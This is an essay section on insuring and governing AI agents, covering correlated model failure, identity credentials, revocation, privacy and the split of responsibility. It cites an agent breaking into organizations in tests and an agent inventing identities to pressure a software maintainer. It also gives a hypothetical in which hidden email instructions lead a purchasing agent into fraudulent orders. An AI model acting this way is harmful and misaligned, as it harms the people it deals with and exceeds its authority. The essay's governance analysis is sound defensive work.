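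Shared models make insuring AI agents harder than ordinary insurance. Suppose an insurer covers 200 agents, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. It should expect to pay $20 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than ten claims in one year is below one in 100,000, so $100 million in reserve would almost always be enough. If all 200 agents run on one model and a single flaw makes them all fail together, the expected payout is still $20 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance of losing $2 billion. It could limit how many agents it covers on any one model, but it would need to know which model each customer uses and when that changes.

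Insurers also have little reason to prevent harm that nobody claims for, even if their policies cover it. Armilla's policy, for example, covers damage to third parties' property and claims for defamation. But someone whose server is damaged by an insured agent can't sue if she doesn't know about the damage or can't show which agent caused it. When Claude broke into real organizations during Irregular's tests, the first two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed. Small harms to many people, such as when a sales agent pressures thousands of them into poor purchases, may also never produce a claim worth bringing. Identifying agents would help with part of this problem, because victims could more easily show which agent harmed them.

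### Identity credentials for agents

People normally read a security certificate while deciding whether to buy a product. But an online shop that receives an order from an unknown agent has a few seconds to decide whether to accept it, and needs to know who will answer for it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose shared technical systems for such encounters, separate from the agents themselves. These systems would connect actions to the agents and people behind them, shape how agents interact, and help people detect and repair harm.

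Three of their proposals concern the first of these functions. Identity binding would link an agent to a legally responsible person or company. Certification would let others check claims about an agent's properties or behavior. An agent ID would distinguish one running copy of an agent from others. These IDs are necessary because thousands of customers may use the same product at once, and blocking all of them for one copy's misconduct would be excessive.

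In a hypothetical example, a museum sets up a purchasing agent on a frontier developer's model. A credential issuer checks that the museum exists and that its head of purchasing has authorized the agent, then issues a digital credential containing the agent's ID, the museum's name, a limit of $5,000 per order, an expiry date and the issuer's signature. The museum also gets a secret key, which its agent uses to sign messages.

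The agent orders 40 display lamps from a wholesaler for $3,200 and sends the credential with the signed order. The wholesaler's computer checks that the agent's signature matches the credential, so a thief who has only copied the credential can't use it. It also checks the issuer's signature, the expiry date and the spending limit, and confirms that the wholesaler trusts the issuer and that the issuer hasn't withdrawn the credential. The order passes, and both sides record it with the agent's ID and the time.

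Two weeks later, a stranger sends the museum an email with hidden instructions. The agent reads it and places 12 orders of $4,900 each for lamps to be delivered to the stranger's warehouse. Every order passes every check. The next morning an accountant notices the $58,800 in charges. The log records which agent placed the orders and which email it had just read. The museum stops the agent and tells the issuer, which marks the credential as withdrawn so that any seller that checks it will refuse the agent.

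Some credentials for AI agents already exist, including some adapted from the certificates that websites have used for decades. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests since 2025, so websites can confirm that the requests come from it, although the signature doesn't identify the user. Later that year, Google published its Agent Payments Protocol, in which signed records show what a user authorized, and Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets merchants recognize approved shopping agents. No system that covers agents across companies and kinds of business appears to be in wide use.

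| Step | In use by 2026 | Still mostly a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent presents an identifier | Some products sign their requests | An ID for each running copy, whatever model it uses |
| The other party checks the issuer and the responsible person | Signature checks; separate payment schemes | Agreement on which issuers to trust; a dependable link to a legally responsible person outside those schemes |
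| Both sides log the action | Each company's own records | Compatible records that an investigator could combine |
| The issuer withdraws the credential | An issuer can cancel keys or accounts in its own system | Prompt notice to everyone who might deal with the agent |

A withdrawn credential still works until sellers next check the list of withdrawn credentials. If they download the list once a day, the museum's agent could keep trading for nearly 24 hours. Credentials that expire after an hour would shorten this delay, but every agent would then need a new one each hour, and trade would stop if the issuer's computers failed.

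Withdrawing an agent's credential doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Chan and colleagues separately propose rollbacks, which would reverse an agent's actions much as a bank can reverse some fraudulent payments. Rollbacks could work for an order that hasn't shipped, but not for a confidential document that the agent has already sent to someone.

Agents can also operate without credentials. During AISI's exercise, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer who maintained public software. The volunteer could have asked for a credential, but an agent posing as a person would presumably have claimed not to need one. Credentials identify agents whose owners want them identified, and they constrain other agents only where people are willing to refuse to deal with anyone who lacks one.

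### Privacy, control and false confidence

An agent's ID can reveal a lot about its owner. If a woman's agent uses the same ID at a pharmacy, a bookshop and a law firm, the three could combine their records about her. The issuer may learn even more, because it finds out where the agent is being used each time a business asks it to verify the credential.

Some technical measures can reduce this. The agent could use a different ID with each seller, and sellers could download a list of withdrawn credentials instead of looking up each one. A credential could also prove that a responsible person exists without naming them. The issuer would keep the name and disclose it only under agreed conditions, such as a court order. This protects most users, but it makes the issuer's records an attractive target for thieves and governments.

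Issuers would also gain power over who can do business. If most large shops accepted credentials from only two companies, losing a credential could stop a small firm's automated purchasing overnight. A frontier developer that issued credentials might favor agents built on its own models. An issuer should therefore have to give reasons for its decisions and hear appeals, though it may need to suspend a credential before the hearing, since the museum's agent could have placed many more orders during one. More competition among issuers would weaken each one's power but would bring back the problem of customers choosing the most lenient issuer.

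The most likely mistake is to assume that an agent with a valid credential is safe. Throughout the fraud, the museum's credential accurately showed who was responsible for the agent and how much it could spend per order, but neither fact made the agent resistant to a malicious email. Shops could attach an AIUC-1 certificate to the agent's ID, which would add some evidence about behavior. But the certificate describes a version that AIUC tested weeks or months earlier, under one set of permissions. A credential would be harder to misread if it separately listed who is responsible for the agent, what the agent may do, what someone tested, and when they tested it.

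### Who is responsible for what

Each party should be responsible for what it can control.

| | Model's developer | Deployer | Issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Make the model resist manipulation; disclose known weaknesses | Limit the agent's tools and permissions; test the finished product | Verify what the credential will state; make its scope clear |
| During use | Look for misuse across customers; warn deployers before changing the model | Watch the agent's actions; keep someone able to stop it | Keep the credential's status current; repeat tests on schedule |
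| After misuse | Correct faults in the model and alert other deployers | Stop the agent, tell the issuer and those affected, pay for harm it is liable for | Suspend or withdraw the credential; find out whether it was careless |

In the museum's case, the developer had trained a model that obeyed instructions in a stranger's email, and the museum had let its agent use a new delivery address without a person's approval. The issuer did what it had promised, since it had never claimed to test the agent. The issuer could still offer a daily spending limit, which would have stopped the fraud after one or two orders. If it had issued the credential to an impostor, or ignored the museum's report for a week, it should have had to pay for some of the damage.

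Much of the cost may fall on the deployer. Fathom points out that an injured customer will sue the company whose name is on the product, not the company that trained the model. Garland objects that older industries are being asked to accept full liability for systems they can neither control nor properly inspect. That exaggerates slightly, because deployers control the agent's tools and permissions, but a deployer such as an airline can't retrain a model that follows hidden instructions.

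Insurance could make this better or worse. A deployer with generous cover may watch its agent less closely, which is why insurers usually make customers pay the first part of any loss. And if deployers' policies pay for faults in the model, the developer loses a reason to correct them. An insurer that has paid a claim can often sue whoever was at fault, so it could recover part of the money from the developer. Contracts between developers and deployers may prevent this. If the museum had agreed to limit the developer's liability to the $2,000 it had paid in fees, its insurer could probably recover no more than that, however clear the fault in the model.
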